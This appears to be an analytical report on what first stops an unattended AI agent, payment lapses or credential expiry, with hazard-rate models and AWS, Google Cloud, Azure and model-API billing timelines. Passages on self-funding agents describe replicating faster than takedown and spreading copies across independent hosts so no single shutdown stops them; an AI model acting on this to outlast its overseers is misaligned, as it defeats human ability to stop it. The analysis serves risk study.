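# Payment failure and credential expiry: which stops an unattended AI agent first

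## What keeps an unattended AI agent running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks a next step, carries it out with software tools, looks at the result and picks again. Many agents run for a few minutes with someone watching. Others run for weeks on rented computers, and some keep running after the person who set them up has stopped attending to them. An unattended deployment is an agent that keeps running while nobody maintains its accounts, keys or funding. It can continue only while someone's money pays for its computing and its credentials still work. A credential is a key, token, password or certificate that proves a program may use a service. Whether payment or credentials usually fail first affects how long a forgotten agent can keep acting, and whether a bank, a cloud provider or the holder of a key is most likely to stop it.

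In a hypothetical case, a developer builds an agent to read a few dozen web forums and publish a daily digest. It runs on a server rented from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and keeps its notes in S3, AWS's storage service. It calls a paid model from Anthropic or OpenAI through an API, an interface that lets programs use a service, and publishes under its own domain name. The developer later changes jobs and stops checking on the agent, but leaves it running.

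### What the agent needs each day

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that might fund themselves, lists the running costs as inference (the computing behind each model call), outside tools and APIs, cloud computing and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and waste from failures and retries. The forum-reading agent pays in ordinary money, so it needs only a server, model access, storage and a domain name.

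The AWS account is postpaid, so AWS charges the developer's stored card for the server after each month's use. A running server doesn't need an AWS key to stay on. Credentials matter when a person or program asks AWS to start, stop or change something, so the server itself depends almost entirely on the bill being paid.

An agent needs a way to pay and a valid API key for every model call. According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, most organisations buy credits in advance, and calls stop when the credits run out; organisations with an invoicing arrangement get a monthly bill instead. OpenAI bills API use separately from ChatGPT, according to its *Managing billing for ChatGPT and the API platform*, so a developer with a paid-up ChatGPT subscription may still have no funds for the agent's calls. The agent also sends its API key with each request, so if the key stops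 working, the next request fails.

AWS bills storage together with the server, but the program also needs an access key or a temporary token to read and write data. The domain name is the least urgent item. Registrars usually sell names by the year, and the registrar password matters only when someone has to renew or change something. If the name lapses, the digest's address stops working, but the agent keeps running.

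These dependencies overlap. If AWS suspends the account, the agent loses both its server and its storage. If the same card pays both AWS and the model provider, its expiry affects AWS at the next monthly charge and the model provider only when the credits run low.

### How payment ends a deployment, and how credentials do

A payment lapse is any stop in payment. The simplest kind is a card failure, in which the card expires or reaches its limit, or the bank refuses the charge. AWS's *Credit card declined* explains that AWS then charges the next card on file, so an owner with two cards may never notice that one has failed. The biller may not know why a charge failed. OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?* says that banks typically give the company no detailed reasons.

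A prepaid account stops working when its balance runs out. Anthropic offers auto-reload, which buys more credits whenever the balance falls below a threshold, but an account that uses it depends on the stored card. Anthropic's credits also expire a year after purchase, even if the agent has hardly used them.

In a fraud-triggered closure, a provider shuts an account because its payment or use looks fraudulent, even if no bill is overdue. AWS's guide to reactivating suspended accounts treats suspension with no outstanding charges separately from suspension for debt. Paying more would not help in such a case, and the owner may have to answer an email asking for more information, which an absent owner will not do. On AWS's user forum, the post *User with AdministratorAccess on my AWS account gets error* describes an account that AWS had blocked although its card was valid and the user trying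 to start a server had full permissions. The post does not establish why, and a block of this kind could easily be mistaken for a payment or access fault.

Credentials can expire on a schedule, but how often they do depends on settings that many owners never change. For example, the *API key expiration policy* from Mistral, the French model developer, is off by default. Turning it on limits only new keys, so existing keys without an expiration date still have none. Temporary cloud credentials are designed to expire, but software on the server ordinarily renews them automatically.

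Credential rotation means replacing a credential and disabling the old one. An unattended agent keeps running if an automatic system gives it the new key, but it loses access if a security team rotates keys by hand and forgets to update it. Revocation after a leak is more abrupt. Anthropic's *What should I do if I suspect my API key has been compromised?* advises the owner to delete a suspect key immediately, before anyone has traced which programs still use it.

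### First failure and binding constraint

Suppose the developer left $200 of credit and an API key that expires on day 90. If the agent spends $5 a day, its runway, the time a balance lasts at the current rate of spending, is 40 days, so it stops on day 40 when the credit runs out. Unlimited credit would have kept it running for another 50 days, until the key expired, but a key that never expired would not have extended its run at all.

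The binding constraint is the limit whose removal would most extend the deployment's life. When both dates are known, it is the earlier one, although removing it may gain little. If money runs out on day 40 and the key expires on day 41, unlimited money adds only one day. Across many deployments, the most common first failure may not be the binding constraint. For example, in a group of ten agents, seven might run out of money on day 40 and have keys that expire on day 50, while the other three have keys that expire on day 10 and enough money to last until day 210. Payment failure stops seven of the ten, but removing the payment limit would add 10 days to each of those seven and nothing to the others, an average of 7 days across all ten. Removing the credential limit would add 200 days to each of the other three, an average of 60.

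Even a perfect count of what stopped each agent would therefore answer only part of the question. If an agent runs out of money on day 40, nobody can observe when its key would have expired. Statisticians call this a competing risks problem, in which any of several causes could end the thing being studied, but an observer sees only the first one to occur.

### Why logs mislead about the cause

It is hard to tell from an agent's records whether payment or credentials failed first, because a provider that suspends an unpaid account also makes its keys stop working. Answering a question on AWS's forum, *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, David C explained that every API call from a suspended account fails and the owner cannot reach running servers, although AWS does not immediately shut them down and charges continue to accrue. One customer whose account AWS had suspended over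 a bill wrote, in *AWS account still suspended 5 days after payment*, that "authentication is being blocked by the suspension itself". Another, in *Urgent EC2 instances running but inaccessible after overdue payment cleared*, saw every server marked as running but could not connect to any of them.

Providers' error messages can also make payment and credential failures hard to tell apart. In AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API*, the reference for its rented servers, the error AuthFailure means AWS could not validate the credentials, and the advice is to check the credit card details as well as the keys. AWS's *Error responses* covers storage, and OpenAI's *Error codes* and Anthropic's *Claude API errors* cover model access. The numbers below are the status codes a program receives when a request fails.

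| Service | Payment or account trouble | Credential trouble |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, servers | AuthFailure can point to card details; a blocked account also has its own error | AuthFailure; RequestExpired can mean expired temporary credentials |
| AWS, storage | 403 for an account problem | 403 for an unknown key, 400 for an expired token |
| OpenAI, models | 429 for an empty balance or a spending limit | 401 for a revoked or deleted key |
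| Anthropic, models | 402 for a billing problem; 400 or 429 for a spending limit | 401 for a revoked or expired key |

If a storage log records only the number 403, an operator can't tell whether the account has a problem, the key is unknown, or the request lacked permission. The full error text distinguishes these cases. At OpenAI, an empty balance is more likely to be confused with heavy traffic, because the same 429 response can also mean that a program is sending requests too fast, as OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains. The usual remedy for that is to wait and retry. Retrying doesn't fix an empty balance, so a badly written agent could keep retrying for as long as its server runs. Anthropic has a separate code for billing problems, which makes this mistake harder to make.

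Field reports do not clearly separate payment failures from credential failures. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents run on a limited budget and mentions that authentication failures increased as the budgets fell. It does not show a causal link, and there probably was no simple one, because the budget was the project's own accounting and its decline would not by itself make an outside website refuse a login. The paper also reports that sign-up checks and login systems across the web are designed for human users. Vendors tend to group the causes together. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Credit Card*, a GPU-Bridge marketing post without data, says the typical agent stops because of an expired key, a card at its limit or a billing alert, but does not say which is most common.

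### Four ways of funding an agent

The sponsor is the person or organisation that pays for an agent's compute, knowingly or not. Whether payment failure or credential expiry stops the agent first depends a good deal on who the sponsor is.

If an agent runs on the card of an owner who has forgotten about it, there is no balance to run down. The card keeps paying until it expires or the bank declines a charge. Payment cards usually stay valid for several years, which leaves time for a credential to fail first. It is fairly common for people to forget services they have left running. In a comment under AWS's reactivation guide, one reader describes starting services while studying for an exam and never shutting them down. The bill went unpaid, the account was suspended, and years later the reader could no longer remember the login. Even an owner who tries to stop a service may not succeed. AWS's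 *Understanding unexpected charges* warns that Elastic Beanstalk, a tool for running web applications, automatically relaunches what the owner stops unless the owner first terminates the whole environment.

Agents that spend through a person's connected accounts are now consumer products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced "dots" on 29 September as agents that keep working between conversations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that on 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can run around the clock. Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026) reports that a dot can sign in to websites with saved passwords, if the user allows it, and can buy through ChatGPT Wallet, so far only in the United States. Every payment needs the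 user's approval. If the user stopped responding, the dot would therefore stop buying things at once, but the subscription that pays for its computer and model would presumably renew for as long as the card could be charged.

A fixed balance has the most predictable end. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that do AI research, each agent receives a set budget and can check what remains. When the budget is gone, every operation that costs money stops, including any training run in progress. Masumori and colleagues gave their agents a starting balance of $600. None earned enough to continue after it ran out, and the researchers then kept them going on $15 a day. With a fixed balance, payment fails before credentials expire unless the balance is large or the keys are short-lived.

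*The agent's own earnings.* An agent breaks even when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs over the same period. Qu and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

where the terms on the right are the five running costs listed earlier. The condition concerns an average, so a self-funding agent still needs reserves for a bad month. Past that point money stops being the obvious limit and the accounts take its place: Qu and colleagues note that shutting down the host can disable such an agent whatever its balance. The condition is a long way from what the OpenLife agents managed. Their first independent income was a single $5 book sale on day 85, a third of the $15 that the researchers were by then supplying each day.

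When an agent runs on a stolen key or a stolen card, the bill goes to the victim. The agent may hit a spending limit first; otherwise, how long it runs depends on when the victim notices. OpenAI's *Unauthorized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* tells cardholders to contact their bank immediately and explains how to request a refund, and Anthropic advises deleting a suspect key at once. One discovery can therefore cut off both the money and the credential on the same afternoon, so the time to detection matters more than which of the two failed first.

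### The available evidence

No dataset records why unattended agents stop, so the evidence on whether payment or credentials fail first is indirect. A mathematical model can predict which failure should come first, but only from assumed rates for each. Providers publish what happens after a missed payment, but not how often it happens. AWS, for instance, closes a suspended account unless its owner reinstates it within 30 days. Researchers have measured how long keys and tokens stay valid, mostly without knowing whether an agent was using them. Field deployments are the closest to unattended operation, but they involve few agents, and people usually intervene. In OpenLife, people created the accounts and repaired failures. Case reports of stolen keys and fraudulent accounts cover only the cases that somebody noticed, and cryptocurrency payment records show transfers but not why they stopped.

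## A model of which failure comes first

Some designers of blockchain agents write code that requires both money and a working credential. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a public blockchain that counts as alive only while its key is valid, its record of activity keeps advancing and its balance is above zero. Rented servers have no such combined check. The AWS bill comes due, the model credits run out and the API key expires on separate timetables, so predicting the first failure means describing each timetable and comparing them.

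### Runway and hazard rates

A balance has the simplest timetable, because anyone who knows the agent's spending can work out when the money will be gone:

$$\text{runway} = \frac{\text{balance}}{\text{daily spending} - \text{daily income}}$$

The denominator is net daily spending. An agent with $600 that spends $20 a day and earns $5 has a runway of 40 days. If income matches or exceeds spending, the formula gives no end date, which is too optimistic for reasons explained below.

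Keys are less predictable. Unless it has an expiry date, a key works normally until the day someone disables it. The usual way to describe this is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still working fails. Suppose a key has a constant hazard of 11% a year. Out of 10,000 working keys, about three fail on the first day, and each later day removes the same small fraction of those that remain. The share still working after *t* years is

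$$S(t) = e^{-0.11t}$$

which comes to 90% after one year and 64% after four.

Now give payment a hazard as well. Let *p* be the yearly hazard of payment failure and *c* the yearly hazard of credential failure, and suppose for the moment that both are constant and that neither affects the other. The deployment reaches time *t* only if money and key have both lasted that long. The chance that payment ends the run in a short interval around *t* is the chance of getting that far, multiplied by *p* and the length of the interval. Adding up all the intervals gives

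$$P(\text{payment first}) = \int_0^\infty p\,e^{-(p+c)t}\,dt = \frac{p}{p+c}$$

With a payment hazard *p* of 33% a year and a credential hazard *c* of 11%, payment fails first in 33 cases out of 44, or 75%. The average run lasts 1/(*p* + *c*), or about 2.3 years.

Medical statisticians use the same model for patients who could die of several causes. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, describe it in two steps. First, the sum of the hazards determines when a failure happens. Then each hazard's share of that sum at that moment determines which failure it is. The hazards don't have to be constant, so the model also works for a key that becomes more or less likely to fail as it ages.

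In this model, the most likely first failure is always the binding constraint, as long as every deployment faces the same constant hazards. Without any payment limit, the average run in the example would rise from 2.3 years to 1/0.11, or 9.1 years. Without any credential limit, it would rise only to 1/0.33, or 3.0 years. Payment is three times as likely to fail first, and removing its limit adds nine times as much running time. Among the ten agents in the earlier example, the most common first failure was not the binding constraint because those agents had very different balances and keys.

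The model can include fraud-triggered closure as a third hazard, *f*. If a closure counts as a payment-side failure, the payment side's share becomes (*p* + *f*)/(*p* + *f* + *c*), so any closure risk raises it. The worked examples below set *f* to zero, so they slightly understate that share.

### Example A: a fixed balance

If daily spending equals OpenLife's later allowance of $15, its $600 starting balance lasts 600/15 = 40 days. That rate is plausible for an agent that runs continuously, since Qu and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, for MiniMax M2.5, a low-priced model.

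For the key, take the 11% yearly hazard. It comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), in which the security company reports that 64% of the working keys it found leaked in 2022 still worked about four years later. The chance that such a key fails within 40 days is

$$1 - e^{-0.11 \times 40/365} = 0.012$$

or about 1.2%. Money ends the run in nearly 99 cases out of 100.

Suppose instead that the provider or the owner's company makes every key expire after 90 days, and the agent starts with a new one. The hazard of the key expiring is then zero until day 90, when expiry is certain. The crossover balance, at which money and key run out on the same day, is the days left on the key multiplied by net daily spending, or 90 × $15 = $1,350. An agent runs out of money before its key expires only if it starts with less than that.

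| Balance | Runway at $15 a day | Chance the key fails first at 11% a year | First failure with a 90-day key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 40 days | 1.2% | money |
| $1,350 | 90 days | 2.7% | both on the same day |
| $6,000 | 400 days | 11% | key |
| $34,500 | 2,300 days | 50% | key |

Without forced expiry, a prepaid agent needs a balance of about $34,500 before its key is as likely as its money to fail first. Forced expiry lowers that balance to $1,350. The key's expiry setting is therefore a better guide to what will stop the agent than a rough idea of the balance.

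The key may also be partway to expiry when the owner stops paying attention. If it is equally likely to have anywhere from zero to 90 days left, the $600 agent, whose money lasts 40 days, has a 40/90 (44%) chance of losing its key first. The odds are even at $675, which lasts 45 days, so forced expiry can matter even to a small deployment.

### Example B: a forgotten card

On a postpaid account, payments work until the card expires. If we assume that cards are valid for four years and that the owner forgot about the agent at a random point in the card's life, the card had between zero and four years left at that point, all equally likely. The key has the same 11% hazard as before.

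The card fails first if the key outlasts it. For a card with *t* years left, the chance of that is the key's survival share after *t* years. Averaging over the four years gives

$$\frac{1}{4}\int_0^4 e^{-0.11t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-0.44}}{0.44} = \frac{0.356}{0.44} = 0.81$$

Averaging four cases gives a rough check without calculus. The key outlasts the card about 95% of the time if the card has six months left, 85% if it has one and a half years, 76% if it has two and a half, and 68% if it has three and a half. The average is 81%.

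The assumed card life makes little difference. The result is 85% with three-year cards and 77% with five-year cards. The card also limits the length of a run far more than the key does. The average run lasts about 1.7 years. A key that never failed would extend it only to 2 years, the average time left on the card, while a card that never failed would extend it to 9.1 years. The 9.1-year figure assumes the 11% hazard continues well past the four years that GitGuardian observed, so it is best read as "several years".

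Automatic renewal matters much more. When a bank replaces an expiring card, the card network can often pass the new details to the merchant without the owner doing anything. Suppose this works reliably for half of all cards, so they never lapse. The card then fails first in about 40% of cases, half the earlier 81%, and the key's share of first failures rises from 19% to about 60%, even though keys are as durable as before. Once about 38% of cards renew reliably, the key is more likely than the card to fail first. Allignol and colleagues warn of a similar effect in clinical trials: a treatment that lowers the risk of two events can still increase the number of patients who experience one of them, if it lowers the other risk more.

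The 40% figure assumes that half of cards always renew and the other half never do. If every card instead has an even chance of renewing at each expiry date, a card that renews once can still lapse four years later. About 40% of deployments then lose their card at the first expiry date, 13% at the second and 4% at the third, for a total of about 60% across all expiry dates. The same renewal rate can therefore make either the card or the key more likely to fail first.

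### When the agent pays its own way

Both examples have a sponsor whose money is finite or whose card can lapse. Qu and colleagues describe what would change if an agent took over that role, and they divide the path into four levels. At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop the agent by ending the process or revoking its credentials. An agent running on a forgotten card belongs here, even though the sponsor has stopped watching. At Level 2 the agent holds and spends its own money and meets the break-even condition, with expected revenue at least covering its five running costs. At Level 3 it can also start new copies of itself on other machines, and it meets what Qu and colleagues call the persistence criterion:

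$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

New instances appear faster than anyone takes the old ones down. A Level 4 agent can also change its strategies, tools and code as markets and platform rules change. Qu and colleagues present these levels as a forecast and a way to analyse risk, and write that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

An agent that breaks even is unlikely to run out of money, but it can still fail in other ways. In the notation above, earning money reduces *p* but does not change *f* or *c*. Besides its host, a Level 2 agent may depend on an identity-gated account, which a provider opens only for a verified person or company. Whoever controls the host or the account can stop the agent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, similarly notes that a cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each transaction,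 but that an operator can still switch off the agent's model or server.

It may not reduce *p* to zero either, because bills fall due on particular days. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 language models each ran simulated online shops for a year, five times, starting with ¥100,000 each time. Revenue sat in escrow for nine days after a sale, and no shop received any of it before day 15. Two runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any of their revenue had arrived, and ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. On 66 of the 177 mornings when a shop's bank account was overdrawn, the agent could have covered the gap with money already in its sales wallet but hadn't transferred it.

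A larger reserve helps, and a standard approximation shows how much. If the agent's average daily surplus is *m*, its daily results vary around that average with standard deviation *σ*, and it starts with a balance *B*, then

$$P(\text{ever running out}) \approx e^{-2mB/\sigma^2}$$

An agent that earns an average of $1 a day more than it spends, with typical daily swings of $20, has about a 5% chance of ever running out of money if it starts with $600. If it starts with $200, the chance is 37%. An agent that only breaks even on average is certain to run out eventually.

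It is hard to judge how close any agent is to breaking even. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test on real freelance projects in which leading agents completed 2.5% of the work, and they note that few evaluations count an agent's costs as well as its revenue. Models have improved greatly since then. The best performer in E-Commerce Bench turned its ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1.43 million, though in a simulated market where model calls were free. Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-funding is too difficult by saying that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow niche or some of the time. That is reasonable, but an agent that earns only some of the time needs a balance large enough to cover its costs when it isn't earning.

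Making copies doesn't solve a money problem. Suppose every copy starts with $600 and spends $15 a day. To keep their number steady, each copy must fund one replacement every 40 days, which takes $15 a day, the same amount it would need to break even. Copying can spread the risk of losing a host, an account or a key, but only if the copies don't all depend on the same one.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, present a later population model along these lines. They use one constant rate for losses from exhausted compute budgets, expired credentials, lost permissions and detection, and a population grows only if additions exceed total losses. When agents work together, the model has a critical population size, below which the group shrinks and above which it grows. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory and don't offer it as a numerical prediction. A single loss rate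 suits their question because a population shrinks just as fast whichever cause removes its members, but it can't be used to tell whether agents were lost to payment failure or credential expiry.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The finding that an agent with a few hundred dollars, normal spending and a key with no expiry date runs out of money first is robust. The other two results depend more on the assumptions. The crossover at $1,350 moves with every change in spending, and the forgotten card is the first failure only if renewal is uncommon or unreliable.

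Keys seem to fail faster when they are young. GitGuardian reports that 23% of the working keys it found in 2025 had stopped working when it retested them. Even if those failures all happened within six months, a hazard of about 52% a year, the $600 agent's key would have less than a 6% chance of failing before its money ran out. But among the 2022 keys, the share still working fell only from nearly 70% to just over 64% in the latest year, a hazard of about 9%. At that rate, an unrenewed card fails first about 84% of the time instead of 81%.

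Payment and credentials can also fail together. When an employee leaves, a company may cancel their card and disable their accounts in the same week. Suppose, for illustration, that events that remove both have a hazard of 10% a year. Among cards that nobody renews, the card then fails first in 68% of cases, the key in 17%, and both together in 15%. If half the cards always renew, each outcome occurs in roughly a third of cases, so it makes little sense to ask whether payment or credentials usually fail first.

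Better records would not fully settle how the two failures are linked. Allignol and colleagues note that data showing only the first failure are generally not enough to determine whether the times of the different failures depend on each other. This is a particular problem for the binding constraint, because identifying it means making a claim about what would have happened next. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* explains that a survival curve for one cause describes a world without the others only if the causes are independent, which is often an unreasonable assumption. It may well be unreasonable here, since owners who neglect their cards probably neglect their keys too. The deployments that lose a card first would then be the ones with the longest-lasting keys, and removing the card limit would add even more time than the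 example suggests.

*Flexible spending.* An agent or its operator can partly control spending. Masumori and colleagues at first woke their agents every five minutes, and waking up only to go back to sleep consumed most of the daily budget. They lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. If the $600 agent cut its spending from $15 to $5 a day, its money would last 120 days, so a 90-day key would expire before the money ran out. The crossover balance would fall from $1,350 to $450. With the 11% hazard, a key without an expiry date would have only about a 16% chance of failing first, even if the agent spent $1 a day and had a runway of 600 days. Server rent and other fixed charges limit how far an agent can cut its spending.

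The model ends at the first failure, but payment failures are often easy to reverse. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, write that an agent on a blockchain "can only go bankrupt". It freezes when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction, and anyone can revive it by topping up the wallet, even decades later. They also note that no key expires when the owner dies. Their scenario is fictional, but it shows that an empty balance can stop an agent temporarily. An ordinary cloud account leaves much less time to restore the agent, because the provider eventually closes the account, and an absent owner is unlikely to pay before then.

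Owners can automate renewal for balances and keys as well as cards. With auto-reload, the agent with the $600 balance no longer stops on day 40 and should last about as long as the agent on a forgotten card. Automatic key rotation likewise keeps a 90-day expiry from stopping an agent. An owner who has automated only payment or only key rotation should expect the other to fail first.

When the card renews reliably, payment fails mainly through fraud-triggered account closure. For the $600 agent without auto-reload, the closure hazard would have to be about 1.7% a day for closure to be as likely as not to happen before the money ran out. That rate is hard to imagine for an ordinary customer, though not for an account opened with a stolen card. If the card always renews, closure is the only payment failure left, so for an agent whose key has an 11% yearly hazard, payment would again be the likelier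 first failure if the provider closed more than 11% of such accounts a year.

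## Provider rules: failed cards, unpaid bills and empty prepaid balances

In the model above, an agent stops as soon as its payment fails, which is nearly what happens on a prepaid account. On a postpaid account, the agent keeps running while the provider tries to collect the money and then decides how long to wait. Contracts and help pages describe these steps, though some don't state how many days the provider waits.

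### From a failed charge to deletion at AWS

Suppose the forum-reading agent's AWS account has only one card, which expires on 31 March, and AWS never receives the new details. AWS bills at the start of each month for the previous month, so the first failure comes in early April, when AWS tries to collect for March and the bank declines the charge.

From that point, AWS may suspend the account as soon as it gives notice. Its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, sets no waiting period for missed payments. Answering a customer on AWS's forum, Kraig E. said that AWS generally sends an email once it confirms that a first bill is unpaid, followed by more automated emails, and that it can suspend the account at any time in the month. He could not confirm how many emails a customer gets. The developer would probably have had some warning, at an address they may no longer read.

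If AWS suspends the account on 20 April, API calls fail and nobody can reach the servers, as David C's forum answer explained. The forum-reading agent can do no more useful work, because it can no longer read or save its notes in S3. It is less clear whether an agent that keeps its notes on the server's own disk would also stop. AWS does not terminate the servers at once, and the forum answer leaves open whether a program on one of them could still send requests to outside services. If it could, the agent might go on spending its model credits, and nobody could log in to stop it.

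Charges can keep accruing during suspension, but the 2026 agreement lets AWS choose not to bill for that period unless the customer has the account reinstated. An owner who has it reinstated could therefore owe money for weeks in which the agent did nothing.

If nobody pays, AWS closes the account 30 days after suspension, on 20 May. AWS's guide to closing accounts gives a further 90 days, here until 18 August, before AWS permanently closes the account and deletes its contents. However, AWS must receive the full balance within 30 days of closure, by 19 June, so a payment in July would be too late even though the data might still exist.

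AWS's pages give different figures for the last of these dates. Its guide to reopening accounts also gives 90 days, as did Kraig E., but according to its reactivation guide, closure becomes permanent after 60. The shorter figure may come from the fact that 60 days after closure is 90 days after suspension. The contract commits AWS to less than any of these pages describe. AWS must leave a customer's data untouched for 30 days after an ordinary termination, but not when it ends the agreement for cause, and a bill still unpaid 30 days after suspension counts as cause.

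If the developer registered the digest's domain name through AWS, they lose that too. After the account closes, AWS sends daily emails for up to five days and then suspends the domain. Depending on the registrar, AWS either deletes the name within 30 days or releases it to the registrar.

### Google Cloud and Azure

How fast an agent spends can affect how soon Google Cloud discovers a bad card. Some postpaid accounts have a payment threshold, and Google charges the card each time accrued costs reach it, then charges the remainder on the first of the next month. Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* gives the example of a €500 threshold and a €1,675 month, which produces three charges of €500 and one of €175. An agent costing €15 a day would not reach that threshold within a month, so its card could stop working weeks before Google tried to charge it. An agent costing €150 a day would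 reach the threshold within four days, and Google would try the card then.

After a declined payment, Google Cloud "might" stop the customer's services, and it may also slow them down or block access to certain workloads. Google does not publish how many days pass before it takes any of these steps. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded a clause that lets Google suspend services after any late payment. In September 2026, Google extended the clause to customers who pay by a slower method, such as a bank transfer, if it reasonably judges that they might not pay. Those customers can lose service before any bill is overdue.

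When Google suspends a billing account, it stops every service in every project that shares the account. Some machines may run briefly while the shutdown takes effect, and the customer owes for that time. If the account stays invalid for what Google calls "a protracted period", the company may permanently remove machines and other resources. Google Cloud's guide to restarting services describes a 30-day recovery period, but it applies to projects that someone has shut down, so an owner with an unpaid bill can't count on it. In *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, a customer called elec2rak reported losing a machine and almost ten years of data after paying about a month late. This is only one complaint, but it suggests that deletion can come sooner than a customer would expect from AWS's timetable.

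Microsoft handles unpaid bills on Azure, its cloud service, in named stages. According to *Azure subscription states*, a Microsoft document from about 2024, a Past Due subscription still works in full. In the Warned state, resources are offline but recoverable, and Microsoft does not charge for the subscription. In the Disabled state, Azure releases the customer's virtual machines from their hardware and makes storage read-only. This state lasts 1 to 90 days, depending on the subscription type, and is followed by permanent deletion. Microsoft's *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription* adds that the customer gets an email and an alert in the web console when a payment fails. Neither document says how long the Past Due stage lasts, though that stage matters most to a running agent.

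Read-only storage can be mistaken for a permissions problem. An agent that runs on another company's server and keeps its notes at Azure could still read them but not save new ones. Its log would show refused writes, much as if somebody had reduced the permissions on its key.

The clouds also differ in what happens if someone eventually pays the bill, such as a finance department that settles an old invoice without knowing what it was for. AWS restores services automatically, usually within minutes of a full card payment. Azure can take up to 24 hours to reactivate a subscription, but most resources then resume without any action, according to Microsoft's guide to disabled subscriptions. A forgotten agent could therefore start running again on either cloud, provided its software launches when the machine starts. On Google Cloud, someone may have to restart virtual machines by hand, so an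 unattended agent could stay offline.

Providers also differ in what happens when a free trial ends. Azure gives new customers $200 of credit for 30 days, then disables the subscription unless they upgrade. According to AWS, customers who chose its paid plan move to pay-as-you-go charges after six months or when their free credits run out, and their accounts stay open. Google Cloud's $300 welcome credit lasts up to 90 days, after which the company bills further cloud use to the stored payment method, according to *Billing*, its guide for Gemini users. A forgotten experiment running on trial credit would therefore stop after a month at Azure, but at AWS or Google Cloud it could keep running and charge the customer's card.

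A few smaller or more specialised providers do publish a timetable. The strictest is in *Why did I get my account suspended?* from Alchemy, which sells developers access to blockchain data. Alchemy tries the card when it issues an invoice and every 24 hours afterwards, and suspends the account after three failures, or about two days. Alibaba Cloud generally gives pay-as-you-go customers 15 days before it stops their running resources. According to *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*, the storage company Wasabi keeps the account fully active for 30 days while it retries the payment, then blocks uploads. It blocks all access after day 60 and deletes the account at day 90.

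Because of these delays, a credential can fail after the payment has failed but before the provider acts. A key with an 11% yearly hazard has a less than 1% chance of failing in that window, even if it lasts 30 days. If a key is equally likely to have any time from zero to 90 days left, the chance is about 2% during Alchemy's two days, 17% during Alibaba Cloud's 15, and 33% before Wasabi blocks uploads. In those cases the log would show the expired key but not the unpaid bill that was about to end the deployment.

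### Why an expired card often keeps paying

Payment cards are usually valid for three to five years. When a card expires, the bank account or credit line behind it normally stays open. The bank sends a replacement shortly before the expiry date, often with the same number and a new date. Whether a subscription continues then depends on whether the merchant gets the new details.

Visa, Mastercard and other card networks run services that update stored card details. The bank reports the new number or expiry date to the network. Before billing, the merchant submits its stored cards, usually through its payment processor, and the network returns the new details or a notice that the account has closed. A merchant can skip this step by storing a network token, a substitute number that works only for its own charges. The network records which card the token stands for and updates that record when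 the bank replaces the card, so the token keeps working. Some banks also approve a recurring charge with the old expiry date, because they can see that the account is open and that the same merchant has charged it before.

So if the developer's bank issued a new card in March, AWS might well have collected its April payment without the developer doing anything. This requires the bank, the network and the merchant all to take part, and the account to be open. If the developer had changed banks, or the card belonged to a former employer who cancelled it, the network would have no new details to pass on and the April charge would fail.

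In the model's forgotten-card example, the key became the likelier first failure once about 38% of cards renewed reliably, so the result depends on the share of renewals that succeed. Cloud contracts are little help in estimating that share because they cover what happens after a charge has failed. Decline rates for recurring charges would be a poor substitute, because a charge that the bank refuses on Monday and accepts on Thursday counts as a decline but doesn't stop an agent. Many of the available rates also come from companies that sell software for recovering failed payments and gain from making the problem look large.

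Service can end if nobody updates an expired card. Google lists invalid or expired payment methods, declined payments and overdue balances among the problems that can lead it to suspend a billing account.

A second card on the account helps, though less than automatic renewal. Google Cloud, like AWS, can charge a backup card if the main one fails. Under the model's assumptions for cards that nobody renews, payment lasts until the later expiry date, which is on average 2 years and 8 months away, compared with 2 years for one card. Both cards fail before the key in 75% of cases, compared with 81% for a single card.

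Recurring charges can fail even when the card is valid. In India, central bank rules can prevent a company from collecting larger sums automatically. Google Cloud warns new customers there that automatic payment may fail once their costs exceed ₹5,000. Microsoft notes in its guide to paying Azure bills that the central bank raised the limit to ₹15,000 in June 2022. Under either figure, an agent could run for months and then lose its funding because one month's bill was higher than usual. Azure also doesn't accept virtual cards or prepaid cards such as gift cards, so a sponsor can't limit how long an agent runs there by giving it a card with a small fixed balance.

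### Credits for model APIs

The main model providers have moved most small customers to prepayment. New OpenAI API accounts are prepaid, most Anthropic customers buy credits in advance, and since 23 March 2026 Google may require new Gemini API users to prepay. At all three, model calls stop when the balance runs out.

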